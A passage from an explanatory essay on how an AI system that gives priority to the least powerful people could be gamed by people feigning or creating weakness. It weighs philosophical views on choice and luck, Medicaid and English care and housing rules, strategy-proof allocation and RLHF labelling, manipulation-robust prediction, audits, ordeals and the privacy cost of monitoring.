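*Measured power in bits. In the third row, the system has learned nothing about what Omar wants.*

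With learned weights, Omar's new passion makes him look weaker than Ruth, although he can still do everything he could do before. The system also has more reason to help him get a boat, because making ocean sailing possible would raise his score by 1.46 bits, compared with 0.32 under equal weights. A system that learned slowly would ignore passing enthusiasms, and Heitzig and Potham describe the speed of learning as adjustable. But it would still give weight to an expensive taste that someone kept up for years.

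Ruth's modest wishes count against her in the same way. If she cares mostly about gardening, the learned weights give her a higher score than Omar ever had. Cohen criticises this kind of reasoning with the example of Tiny Tim, the cheerful disabled boy from Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who should not be denied a wheelchair just because he needs little to be happy. People who have learned to want only what they can get would be especially likely to lose help under learned weights.

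Equal weights are also awkward because they give useless options as much credit as important ones. Arneson sees no value in being able to trek to the South Pole or eat at the most expensive restaurant in Omsk if one will never want to do either, though he concedes in a footnote that unwanted abilities might help people form healthy preferences. Thomas Scanlon, whose view Cohen discusses, thinks expensive tastes have no claim to help because they are peripheral or idiosyncratic, whether or not anyone chose them. A designer who agreed could leave such goals off the list and weight the rest equally, but people would then try to influence the list.

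Learned weights make it harder for someone to lower their score by giving up options they don't want. Suppose one of Omar's four reachable goals is driving a lorry. If he gives up the licence he never uses, his score falls by 0.42 bits under equal weights. If the system has learned that there is only a 1 per cent chance he wants to drive a lorry, and treats the other seven goals as equally likely, his score falls by only 0.03 bits. Giving up options he might plausibly want still lowers his score under both designs.

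Under equal weights, the system can also end up helping a person with an expensive taste once they spend money on it. Dworkin's best-known example is Louis, who trained himself to need old claret and plovers' eggs. His craving for claret wouldn't change his measured power, but buying it would empty his bank account and leave him unable to achieve other goals. The system would then treat him as poor and replace part of what he had spent. Equal weights therefore don't settle whether the system should help people who chose to become weaker.

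### Proving that someone chose

The simplest answer, which follows from Cohen's 1989 view, is for the system to ignore any weakness a person chose. To do that, it would have to find out who chose their weakness. Cohen admits that there is a vast range of unclear cases between clear fault and clear bad luck. His example is grumpy people, who need more than others to cheer them up, and it is very hard to tell whether they deserve blame or pity. Arneson expects any real agency to be "staggeringly ignorant" of the facts it would need, partly because citizens wouldn't trust a government with the power to collect them.

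Even an assistant that talked to Omar every day might not know whether he sold the car to get more help, to avoid a repair bill or because his eyesight was failing. He might not be sure himself. People also make some of these choices in childhood. According to a Stanford University page on equality of opportunity, children who would rather play than work hard at school don't seem responsible for that choice, at least up to a certain age. They may still have less power at forty because of the choice they made.

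Arneson replies that rough judgements are often possible, for example that some people face much grimmer prospects than others. A system can also assign partial blame. Cohen similarly argues that we shouldn't set the reward for effort at zero just because we can't say exactly how much of the effort deserves reward. If the evidence suggested an even chance that Omar had weakened himself on purpose, the system could give him half the compensation it would give for an accident.

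### Leaving the imprudent without help

Even if the system could prove that Omar chose to be weak, refusing to help him might be too harsh. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson imagines an uninsured driver who causes a crash by making an illegal turn. The ambulance crew learn that the driver was at fault and leave the driver to die. Anderson argues that theories built on the difference between choice and luck can't explain what is wrong with this. Suppose Omar has a heart attack a month after selling his car. An assistant that refused to arrange a lift because he used to have a car would make the same mistake as the ambulance crew.

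Anderson also objects that these theories abandon people who look after others. A parent who stays at home with a disabled child has chosen to earn less, and may come to depend on a partner. Cohen's later exception for choices based on a judgement of value might cover this parent, but it wouldn't cover the careless driver.

Cohen can answer that equality is only one value among several. Even if justice doesn't require others to make up for the results of someone's choice, it's still open whether they should do so out of charity. A system could follow this by guaranteeing everyone a minimum, such as emergency care, food, housing and a way to contact other people, and considering responsibility only when it gives out help above that level. Anderson's more generous proposal would guarantee everyone, throughout their lives, the abilities they need to take part in society as equals, however they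 came to lack them.

Like any top-up to a set line, a guaranteed minimum restores some of the temptation, because people already near the minimum risk little by giving up more. But they can't use it to rise above the minimum. The incentive is therefore weakest for people like Omar, who have much more than the minimum and so would lose a lot, and strongest for those who would have needed help anyway.

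### Inquiries into fault

Investigating people's choices can also be insulting. In *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos* (1998), the philosopher Jonathan Wolff describes someone who can't find work when jobs are plentiful. To get a benefit reserved for the involuntarily unemployed, they have to convince an official that they have no talent any employer wants. Wolff calls this "shameful revelation". The person has to admit their failure to themselves as well as to the official, which is more painful if they are more honest.

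Cohen jokes about an inspector from a Ministry of Equality who calls to ask whether anyone is unusually happy. He accepts that such surveillance would be intolerable, but thinks this is an objection to the method, not the ideal. That is a fair defence of a theory of justice, but it is less useful to someone building a system that collects the information.

Any worst-off-first AI has to ask what people can't do, so some shameful revelation is hard to avoid. If it also asks whose fault that is, Ruth would have to explain why she has no car and persuade the system that she couldn't have had one. Even if a machine embarrassed her less than an official would, it could ask every day and compare her explanation with years of her messages. Limiting questions about fault to large, recent losses that leave a record would spare most people from them.

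### How the law treats people who give things away

Some laws already work this way. Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for nursing-home care, but in most states only for people with very few assets. To stop applicants from giving their savings to their children first, federal law requires states to review the 60 months before an application. If the applicant gave something away or sold it for less than it was worth, the state divides the value given up by the average monthly price of private nursing-home care. Medicaid then refuses to pay for long-term care for that number of months. If a month costs $10,000, someone who gave away $60,000 loses this cover for six months.

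The penalty period used to begin when the person made the gift, so someone with $120,000 could give away half, spend the other half on six months of care, and qualify for Medicaid just as the penalty ended. A law that took effect in 2006 delayed the start until the person needs nursing-home care and would otherwise qualify for Medicaid, by which time they have usually spent the money they kept.

Applicants can avoid the penalty by showing that they made the gift exclusively for some other reason. The law also allows certain gifts, such as a house given to a son or daughter who lived there for at least two years and whose care kept the parent out of a nursing home. States must have a procedure for waiving the penalty if it would endanger someone's life or health, or leave them without food or shelter. The look-back therefore includes the kind of safeguard that Anderson's ambulance case seems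 to require.

England has no fixed look-back period for social care. Under regulations from 2014, if someone gets rid of assets in order to pay less for their care, the council can charge them as if they still had the assets. Official guidance says that avoiding the charges must have been a significant motive, and that it would be unreasonable to assume this about someone who was fit and healthy at the time and couldn't have foreseen needing care. The guidance mentions gifts, gambling and sudden extravagance that is out of character. If Louis took up claret at eighty with a care assessment approaching, the council might charge him as if he still had the money he spent on it, but probably not if he had drunk claret all his life.

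The English rule on homelessness can apply even to people who had no wish to become homeless or to get a council home. Under the Housing Act 1996, people are intentionally homeless if they lose a home they could reasonably have stayed in because of something they deliberately did or failed to do. An act in good faith by someone who didn't know a relevant fact doesn't count as deliberate. Councils don't owe intentionally homeless people the main duty to house them, but they still have to give some help, including temporary accommodation for families with children. Since 2018, councils have also had to take reasonable steps to prevent or relieve homelessness whoever was at fault.

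Two cases show how difficult the rule is to apply. Birmingham's council decided that a mother of four had made herself homeless by falling behind with her rent. Her housing benefit was about £150 a month too low to cover it, and the council thought she could have made up the difference from her other benefits. It treated her arrears as a choice, though they look more like a result of poverty. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that the council had used the wrong test and should have asked what she reasonably needed to spend on her family, not merely whether she could have cut her spending further.

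The other case concerned a woman who left a London hostel for single people because of unpleasant smells, and later had a baby. In 2015 the Supreme Court decided that she was not intentionally homeless. The hostel didn't accept children, so she would have lost her room after the birth even if she had stayed, and her decision to leave was no longer the reason she had no home.

There is little evidence on whether such rules change behaviour. The US Government Accountability Office examined several hundred Medicaid applications from three states and reported in 2007 that about a tenth of the successful applicants had given assets away, typically about $15,000. Most applicants had little to give. An older version of the look-back was in force at the time, so the figure can't be used to work out how many people would have made gifts without one. Counts of people whom councils find intentionally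 homeless have the same limitation, because they leave out tenants who kept up with their rent for fear of the rule.

### Notional assets and notional power

English councils use the term "notional capital" for money that a person no longer has but that still counts when they assess who pays for care. Suppose a man has £60,000, gives £40,000 to his daughter and then needs residential care costing £1,000 a week. His remaining £20,000 is below £23,250, the limit in force since 2010, so he would normally get help with the fees. If the council decides that he made the gift to avoid the fees, it can treat him as still having £60,000 and charge him the full price. It can also claim the unpaid charges from his daughter.

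Each week, the council reduces the notional money by the extra amount the man has to pay because of it. If he pays £1,000 a week and would otherwise have paid £250, the notional £40,000 falls by £750 a week and runs out in about a year. This mirrors what would have happened if he had kept the money and spent it on care.

A worst-off-first AI could use notional power in a similar way. In the earlier example with 6 units of help, Ruth had 2 units of power and Omar destroyed 2 of his 4. The AI could still count all or part of what he destroyed as his.

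| How much of Omar's loss the system counts as notional power | Help for Omar | Omar's real power afterwards | Ruth's real power afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Half | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| All | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Counting all of it reduces the reimbursement rate from 50 per cent to zero and protects Ruth completely. Counting half might suit a case where the evidence is evenly balanced. But if Omar lost the 2 units in a fire and the system wrongly counts them in full, he ends with 4 units while Ruth has 6, and the rule has failed to help the weakest person.

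Notional power would also work against hiding. If the system knows that Omar had savings last year and he can't explain where they went, it could count them without finding out whether he spent them or hid them. But as with the training place awarded on the basis of past power, this would do nothing about savings that Omar had always concealed.

To act on notional power, the system would have to depart from the formula for P, which counts only current options. It would also need a record of what each person could do in previous years, which is far more intrusive than five years of bank statements. And it would have to check who caused the loss. If Ruth's nephew Leo took her wheelchair, treating her as if she still had it would punish her for what he did.

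It is harder to decide how long notional power should last than how long notional money should, because paying for care leaves a person with less money, while speaking Portuguese doesn't use up the ability to speak it. It would make more sense for each notional ability to last about as long as the real one would have. A notional car would lose value over ten years or so, while a notional legal right might last for life. The London hostel case suggests a further limit. If a flood destroyed every car in Omar's street two months after he sold his, his notional car should disappear too, because he would have lost the real one anyway.

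Power that people never built is the hardest to count. English councils can include notional income, which is money someone could get simply by applying for it, such as an unclaimed pension. An AI system could credit Omar with the qualification he would have earned from the evening course. But while a pension office can work out exactly what it would have paid a claimant, nobody knows whether Omar would have passed.

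## Allocation rules and power measures that are hard to manipulate

Working out what Omar could have become takes a lot of guesswork, so a designer might instead look for a rule that gives him no reason to look weak. Economists call a rule strategy-proof if nobody gains by misrepresenting their situation, whatever everyone else does. One example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A person's own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay, so they can safely bid what the item is worth to them.

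### Dividing hours by the uniform rule

The economist Yves Sprumont (1991) studied how to divide a fixed amount among people who each have an ideal share and like a share less the further it is from that ideal. The uniform rule solves this problem. When people want more than there is, it gives everyone what they ask for up to a common limit, set so that the shares add up to the total.

Suppose the assistant has 10 hours, and Ruth wants 7 of them, Omar 3, Ines 1 and Paul 4. The uniform rule sets a limit of 3 hours per person, so Ines gets 1 and the others get 3 each. Ruth would still get 3 if she asked for 70. If the assistant instead divided its time in proportion to requests, asking for 70 would raise her share from 4.7 hours to about 9. Sprumont proved that the uniform rule is the only strategy-proof rule that is also efficient and doesn't depend on people's names.

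The uniform rule works like filling from the bottom, except that it evens out the help people get rather than the power they end up with. This makes it hard to manipulate, but it gives Paul as many hours of help as Ruth even though he has six times her power.

Sprumont's main assumption also rarely holds for power. Most people would always accept another hour of general help, so they would all ask for everything and get 2.5 hours each. The assumption is more realistic for help that becomes a nuisance when there is too much of it, such as home visits or reminders to take medicine, so an AI system could safely use the uniform rule there.

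### Hiding and destroying possessions

Andrew Postlewaite's *Manipulation via Endowments* (1979) considers people who misrepresent what they own. Each person brings goods to an exchange, and a rule decides who leaves with what. Postlewaite wanted the result to be Pareto-efficient and to leave nobody worse off than if they had stayed away. Every such rule sometimes lets people gain by withholding some of their goods and using them afterwards, but some rules prevent people from gaining by destroying their goods.

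Even ordinary markets can reward people for destroying or hiding their own goods. Suppose Omar has 11 apples, Ruth has 10 slices of bread, and a meal takes one of each. Apples are in surplus, so their market price falls to zero and Ruth gets all ten meals. If Omar throws away two apples beforehand, bread is in surplus instead, so its price falls to zero and he gets all nine meals. If he hides the two apples instead, he gets the same nine meals and keeps the apples.

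Postlewaite's theorem doesn't apply directly to a worst-off-first AI, because it concerns goods that people can hand over, and people can't hand over their skills. But a simpler argument leads to a similar conclusion about hiding. Suppose Omar has 4 units of power and can pass for someone with 2 at no cost or risk. To give him no reason to hide, the system has to give someone with 4 units at least as much help as someone with 2. If everyone can hide power this easily, help can never fall as power rises, so the system can't give priority to the weak.

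A rule that favours the weakest therefore works only if people lose something or take a risk by hiding their power, or if the strong don't want the help. It is easier to prevent people from actually giving up power. The earlier calculations showed that filling from the bottom already does this for people who care only about power.

### Lies that cost the liar something

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a related problem, in which people mislead an AI system about what they want. The system is a robot that watches several people act and then acts on behalf of them all. The paper applies a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard (1978). If people's preferences can take any form, a strategy-proof method must give one person the choice, limit the robot to two possible outcomes, or pick randomly between such methods.

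Common methods for learning from several people are also easy to manipulate. Suppose a robot copies the average of what two people do. Omar wants it to spend 6 hours gardening, but Ruth gardens for only 2. Omar can get the average he wants by gardening for 10 hours. Fickinger and colleagues give an algorithm that finds this kind of exaggeration quickly even in more complicated cases.

However, Omar then has to garden for 10 hours, which he may not enjoy. Let β be the weight he puts on the direct results of his own actions, compared with the results of what the robot does later. If every reward is a whole number between 0 and M, misleading the robot stops paying once

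β > M

If he chooses a worse option, he loses at least 1 unit of direct reward, which counts β times, while the robot's response can't be worth more than M to him. If rewards don't have to be whole numbers, the condition becomes β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap in direct reward between someone's best option and a worse one. With M = 10 and γ = 0.1, β has to exceed 100.

Fickinger and colleagues define M as the largest reward from a single step. If the robot acts for many steps, the argument works only if M covers the value of its whole response, which makes the condition harder to meet.

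Lower values of β also help. In one of the paper's examples, three people vote on three options and the system breaks ties at random. Each voter's values for the options add up to 1. Suppose Ines values a new roof at 0.5, a ramp at 0.4 and fresh paint at 0.1, and one of the other voters chooses the ramp while the other chooses the paint. If she votes for the roof, there is a three-way tie, which is worth an average of 0.33 to her. If she votes for the ramp, it wins, which is worth 0.4 to her, so she has a reason not to vote for her favourite.

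Now suppose that voting for an option also gives the voter its value directly, with β = 1. Voting for the roof is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 to Ines, and voting for the ramp is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. She now votes honestly. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that the share of possible values that give a voter a reason to be strategic falls from 1/3 to 1/9. The same geometry gives a general formula for this share:

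1 / (3 × (1 + 2β))

The share keeps falling as β rises but never reaches zero, because someone who is almost indifferent between their two favourites loses very little by voting for their second choice. Honesty can also require a much larger β. In one simulated grid world, the strategic person had a reason to be honest only when β was above about 100.

In an earlier paper with the same title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out that people's own actions matter more to them the longer the robot watches, and less the longer it acts afterwards. An assistant that observed Omar for a week and then helped him for ten years would give him a strong reason to mislead it during that week.

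Still, these results describe when people will do what they like best, and people's preferences may reveal little about their power, meaning what they can do. For example, someone who owns a car may prefer to walk.

### A single strategic labeller

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies a common way of training AI systems, in which people called labellers compare pairs of outputs and the system learns from their answers what to produce.

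An example from the paper shows how a labeller can cheat. Suppose one answer scores ½ for clarity and ½ for politeness, and another scores ¾ for clarity and 0 for politeness. Ruth cares only about politeness and Omar only about clarity. If both are honest, the first answer has a total value of 1 and beats the second, which has ¾. But if Omar pretends to dislike politeness as much as he likes clarity, the first answer's total falls to ½ and the second wins. Omar's real benefit rises from ½ to ¾, while Ruth's falls from ½ to 0.

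Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, one strategic labeller can make a standard method produce almost no benefit even when a very good result was possible. They also show that a method designed to protect the worst-off labeller can be manipulated. In the example, Omar could claim to dislike politeness twice as much as he likes clarity. The first answer would then seem to leave him with −½, so the system would choose the second to protect him.

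Making the method fully strategy-proof doesn't solve the problem. In the worst case, any fully strategy-proof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit, or a tenth with ten labellers. This is again because such a method has to follow one labeller or limit itself to two options.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a remedy that is nearly strategy-proof. It estimates the weight each labeller gives to each feature, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

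Medians are hard to move by exaggerating. If five labellers give politeness weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, the median is 3 and the average is 3.8. If the last labeller claims a weight of 90 instead, the average rises to 20 but the median is still 3.

The guarantee requires that the system can adjust each feature independently and that each labeller's comparisons cover everything the system might end up doing, not just the best behaviour. Under these conditions, the possible gain from lying halves each time the labellers make four times as many comparisons.

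This protection makes learning less efficient. One part of the error shrinks only as the number of labellers grows. Another part grows in proportion to that number, even if the labellers all want the same thing, so if the number doubles, each labeller must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant.

A worst-off-first AI that used medians would also sometimes ignore the person who needs help most. If four of five people put no weight on wheelchair ramps and the fifth gives them a weight of 10, the median is 0 and the average is 2. The method approaches the best outcome for the group only if the median weights are close to the average ones.

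This work also concerns preferences. A labeller lies to change what the system does for everybody, whereas Omar lies about his abilities so that he gets help himself. A system that measures power can at least compare his claims with other evidence.

### Weighting signals by how easy they are to fake

A system can rely less on evidence that people can easily fake. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, assume that everyone has a natural level of each behaviour, and that the cost of moving away from it rises with the square of the distance. If a rule pays β for each unit of a behaviour, and c measures how costly that behaviour is to change, a person shifts it by

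β / c

Here β is the weight a behaviour has in the rule. A standard method chooses the weights that best fit people's natural behaviour, while the robust method chooses the weights that will fit best after people have responded to them. Faking does most damage when some people are better at it than others, because if everyone faked a signal by the same amount, the system could subtract it. In the 2020 version of the study, Björkegren and colleagues estimated that people at the 90th percentile found faking 2.5 times as easy as people at the 10th.

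The researchers tested the method with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use. In some weeks nothing depended on how participants used their phones, which revealed their natural behaviour. In other weeks the app paid them for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, which showed how easily they could change it. In an appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report that c is about 0.03 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. The value is highest for receiving a call because someone else has to make it.

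In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Some knew only what the app was trying to guess, while others also saw the formula and could use a calculator to see how much different behaviour would earn them. The table shows the two formulas for guessing who had a high income, with the shift that the model predicts for a typical participant.

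| Weekly behaviour | c | Standard weight | Predicted shift | Robust weight | Predicted shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.591 | +0.625 | +1.1 | +0.542 | +0.9 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −11.3 | −0.107 | −3.1 |
| Texts received | 0.038 | +0.065 | +1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.058 | 0 | 0 | −0.121 | −2.1 |

*Weights are in US cents per action, from the 2020 version. The shifts are the weights divided by c.*

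Both rules reward making calls, which takes some effort to fake. The robust rule puts much less weight on the total number of texts sent, because anyone can stop sending texts for a week.

Across three prediction targets, disclosing the standard rule raised the typical error from $4.00 to $4.93, or about 23 per cent. Disclosing the robust rule raised its error from $3.80 to $4.31, or 13 per cent, which left it about 8 per cent above the error of the secret standard rule. The 2025 version changes the 8 per cent to 9.3 per cent, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, and keeps the 23 per cent for standard rules.

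The robust rule clearly held up better once people knew it, but that doesn't make it accurate. In the 2020 version, a dozen features of phone use explained only about 2 per cent of the differences in income before anyone had a reason to fake their phone use, so the income rule was already weak and became only slightly worse after disclosure.

Applying the method to power would require new measurements, because the model assumes that raising a behaviour takes as much effort as lowering it. But looking weak is often much easier than looking strong. Omar can stop speaking Portuguese today, while a neighbour who doesn't speak it would need years to learn.

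These measurements may not require a large experiment. Björkegren and colleagues also asked people hypothetical questions about how they would respond to payments. The answers implied that changing how many texts they sent was about a hundred times as hard as it really was. Even so, the researchers predict that an income rule based on these answers would have an error of $3.64 if disclosed, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for the rule based on the experiment. The answers were probably useful because they correctly ranked texting among the easiest behaviours to fake.

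### Secret rules and retraining

Many companies keep their rules secret instead, which works until somebody discovers them. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to work out how a phone-based lender approved loans, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Secrecy may also conflict with European rules that give people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. A worst-off-first AI that kept its rules secret could not make the public commitments that help people plan.

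Companies also retrain their systems as people's behaviour changes, but people can then adapt to the new rule. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, a standard rule had an average squared error of about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining reduced this to about 1,500, but the next round brought it back to 4,200. The robust rule had an error of about 7. The researchers chose the numbers to show how badly retraining can fail, and in other cases it may stabilise.

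### Records instead of answers

An AI system can also avoid asking people about themselves. In 2020, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, replaced the interview it used to decide which homeless people should get housing first with a risk score. The interview relied on people's own accounts of things like their health. The score uses administrative records to predict how likely someone is to be admitted to a psychiatric hospital, be jailed or make frequent emergency room visits within a year if they remain homeless.

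The records are harder to fake than answers, since hardly anyone would go to jail to improve their score. But they show only people's contact with public services, so they can miss people whose weakness includes being unable to get care. Someone who is very ill but afraid of hospitals may look safer than someone who goes often, and a newcomer may have no local records. The county has an alternative assessment for people with too little data.

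### Combining several power measures

A system can combine several power measures so that manipulating one isn't enough. In the earlier example with eight results, Omar lowered only his goal attainment score by botching half his attempts, and only his effective empowerment by always choosing the same result. If the system also measured channel capacity and used the highest of the three scores, his score would stay at 3 bits whichever trick he used. If he actually gave up four of the eight results, all three scores would fall to 2 bits, so the system would detect the loss.

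This works only if the system knows which results he can reach, so it wouldn't detect hidden savings. Like channel capacity on its own, it would also give no priority to someone with dementia. The system could make an exception when a doctor confirmed the condition, but then people would have a reason to lie to doctors.

Heitzig and Potham suggest counterfactual questions as a possible way to handle predictions that change people's behaviour. A system could estimate how well Omar would manage if no help depended on the result. That condition resembles the weeks without incentives in the Kenyan experiment, but an assistant that is already allocating help may no longer have such weeks to learn from.

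### Practical devices

A designer can also change how measured power affects help. The table compares five ways to do this.

| Device | Effect on feigned disempowerment | Effect on real disempowerment | Who may be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline fixed before the announcement | Prevents new hiding | Prevents it | People who become weak later |
| Gradual priority | Makes it less rewarding | Can prevent it | The weakest, who sometimes lose out |
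| Audits | Can prevent it | None | Honest people wrongly accused |
| Help that only the weak want | Makes it pointless | Makes it less rewarding | Weak people who need something else |
| Ordeals | Deter some new applicants | Deter some new applicants | Weak people who can't complete them |

### Baselines and gradual priority

A baseline from before the announcement goes out of date, so the system has to update it. If it does so every December, Omar will make himself look weak that month. Averaging over several years doesn't remove his gain. Suppose the reimbursement rate is 50 per cent and he hides 2 units of power for one year. With an annual baseline, he gets 1 extra unit of help the following year. With a five-year average, he gets 0.2 extra units a year for five years, which is the same total. Averaging also makes someone who has a stroke look only a fifth as weakened in the first year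 as they really are.

Random, unannounced dates are better, since Omar then has to hide his power all the time. Like the American look-back rule, the system would need exceptions, for example for people who have clearly had an accident.

Gradual priority matters most when the help can't be divided, like the training place in the earlier example, which would raise Ana's power from 3 bits to 4 or Ben's from 4 bits to 8. Suppose the system holds a lottery instead of always choosing the weaker person. If the two have equal power, each has a 50% chance, and each bit by which one is weaker raises that person's chance by 25 percentage points.

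If both are honest, Ana has a 75 per cent chance and Ben has 25 per cent, so Ben expects to end with 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 5 bits. If he destroys 1 bit, his chance rises to 50 per cent, but he still expects to end with 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 bits. If destroying the bit raised his chance by any less, he would lose more than he could expect to gain. If he hid the bit instead, he would expect to end with 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 bits, so the lottery reduces the reward for hiding but doesn't remove it.

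Ana, the weakest person, bears the risk, because she misses out on the place a quarter of the time. The Heitzig–Potham system already acts partly at random, so it could produce a similar effect, but its designers would have to tune the randomness to the size of each benefit.

### Audits and penalties

In the four-neighbour example, Omar gained 1 unit by hiding 2. Suppose the system has a 10 per cent chance of detecting this, in which case it cancels the gain and imposes a penalty F. His expected gain is

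0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × F

This is negative only if the penalty exceeds 9. In general, if the gain is G and the chance of detection is p, the penalty must exceed G × (1 − p) / p.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed for a gain of 1 | Penalty needed for a gain of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 396 |
| 10% | 9 | 36 |
| 25% | 3 | 12 |
| 50% | 1 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.44 |

If Omar has already used the extra help and can't return it, the penalty at a 10 per cent chance of detection has to exceed 10 rather than 9.

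An AI assistant may have no way to impose such penalties except by withholding help. Omar gets 2 units of help a year if he is honest, so a 9-unit penalty would mean four and a half years without help. Deterring Ines, who could gain 4 units by hiding everything, would take a penalty of more than 36 units, which is three times Paul's total power. As before, the threat of losing help doesn't deter her. The system would do better to audit people like Ines more often, perhaps by checking everyone whose measured power has suddenly fallen.

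Large penalties also make false accusations more harmful. Suppose the system audits a tenth of 1,000 honest people and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of those it audits. Five honest people then lose 9 units each, and if Ruth is one of them, she loses more than her own 2 units and the 4 units of help combined. These mistakes also weaken deterrence, because honest people can be punished too, so the penalty needed to deter Omar would rise to about 9.5 units.

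Audits, like better information in general, don't deter real disempowerment. Penalties also bring back the Samaritan's dilemma, so a fixed rule or a separate authority might have to handle them.

### Help that only the weak want

Some kinds of help are of little use to strong people. Suppose an hour of general help is worth 1 unit both to Omar and to his nearly blind neighbour, while an hour of having letters read aloud is worth 0.9 units to the neighbour and 0.1 to Omar. If pretending to be nearly blind caused Omar even 0.2 units of inconvenience, he wouldn't do it for an hour of reading, though he might for an hour of general help.

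This could make much of the checking unnecessary, but it works best for specific impairments. Ruth is weak because she has no car and very little money, and almost everyone would like lifts and money. If the system gave her only help that nobody else wanted, it might leave out what she needed most. Restricting the help also gives people fewer options than letting them choose how to use the hours, which is a drawback in a system designed to increase options.

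### Ordeals

An ordeal is a burden that people must bear to get help, such as a long queue or a trip to an office. It can direct help to the people who need it most when they are also the most willing to put up with the burden. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) compared Indonesian villages where people had to apply for a cash programme with villages where officials enrolled eligible households automatically. Recipients were substantially poorer in the villages that required applications, mainly because many better-off people expected to fail the asset test and didn't apply. Making the application slightly more burdensome didn't improve targeting further.

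In the United States, a different kind of burden had the opposite effect. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) studied closures of the government offices that help people apply for disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, the number of recipients fell by 16 per cent but applications fell by only 10 per cent, so the closures disproportionately kept out people who would have qualified. The effects were largest for people with moderately severe conditions and little education.

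Power is particularly hard to screen for with an ordeal. A poor person may have more free time than a rich one, but someone with little power is often short of time, health, transport and patience. Ruth has to take two buses to an office that Ines can drive to in ten minutes.

An ordeal also affects only whether people apply, not what they report when they do. Omar would go through it even if he reported honestly, to get his 2 units of help, so hiding power adds nothing to his burden. For Ines, a queue with a burden of 1.4 units would outweigh the 1.33 units she can gain by hiding 5. But she could still hide all 9 and come out 2.6 units ahead, so the burden would have to exceed 4 units to deter her. If the ordeal burdened Ruth as much, it would take away everything she gains from the system's help.

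### What close monitoring takes away

The audit table suggests that if the system watched people closely enough to detect 90 per cent of hidden power, a small penalty would deter them from hiding it and a harsh one would be unnecessary. But close monitoring itself reduces people's power because it stops them from doing things in private.

The Heitzig–Potham measure can register this loss if the list of goals distinguishes between doing something openly and doing it unobserved. Suppose Omar can do eight things, such as visit a clinic or meet a friend, and can do each either openly or unobserved. He then has 16 goals within reach, or 4 bits of power. If the system watches everything, only the eight open versions remain, and he has 3 bits. If the list leaves out the private versions, surveillance doesn't change his measured power, and the system has no reason to limit its surveillance.

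The loss may be worthwhile if people would otherwise hide a lot. In the four-neighbour example, Ruth ends with 6 units if everyone is honest and 3.5 if everyone hides everything. Suppose close monitoring makes everyone honest but reduces each person's power by m units. Ruth then ends with 6 − m, which is more than 3.5 if m is less than 2.5. If only Omar would hide power without monitoring, and only 2 units, Ruth would end with 5, so monitoring would help her only if m is less than 1. The stronger neighbours would lose power in both cases. Even Paul, who would receive no help if everyone were honest, would have to let the system watch him to prove that he was strong.

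A system could monitor only people who ask for help, but Ruth would then give up her privacy while Paul kept his. Monitoring may also discourage some weak people from asking. A woman hiding from a violent partner has good reasons to keep her address and savings secret, and a system that treated every secret as an attempt to cheat would endanger her. Whoever controls the records would also gain power over the people in them, even if the system used them only to allocate help.

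Designers can collect less data and still keep some accuracy. Each rule in the Kenyan experiment used at most three kinds of phone behaviour, although the researchers had recorded more than 1,000 to find out which were useful. After a similar trial with volunteers, an AI system could collect only the few signals it needs. However, the signals that are hardest to fake may also be the most private. Omar can easily lie about whether he has savings, but faking years of bank statements, medical records and messages to his brother is much harder.
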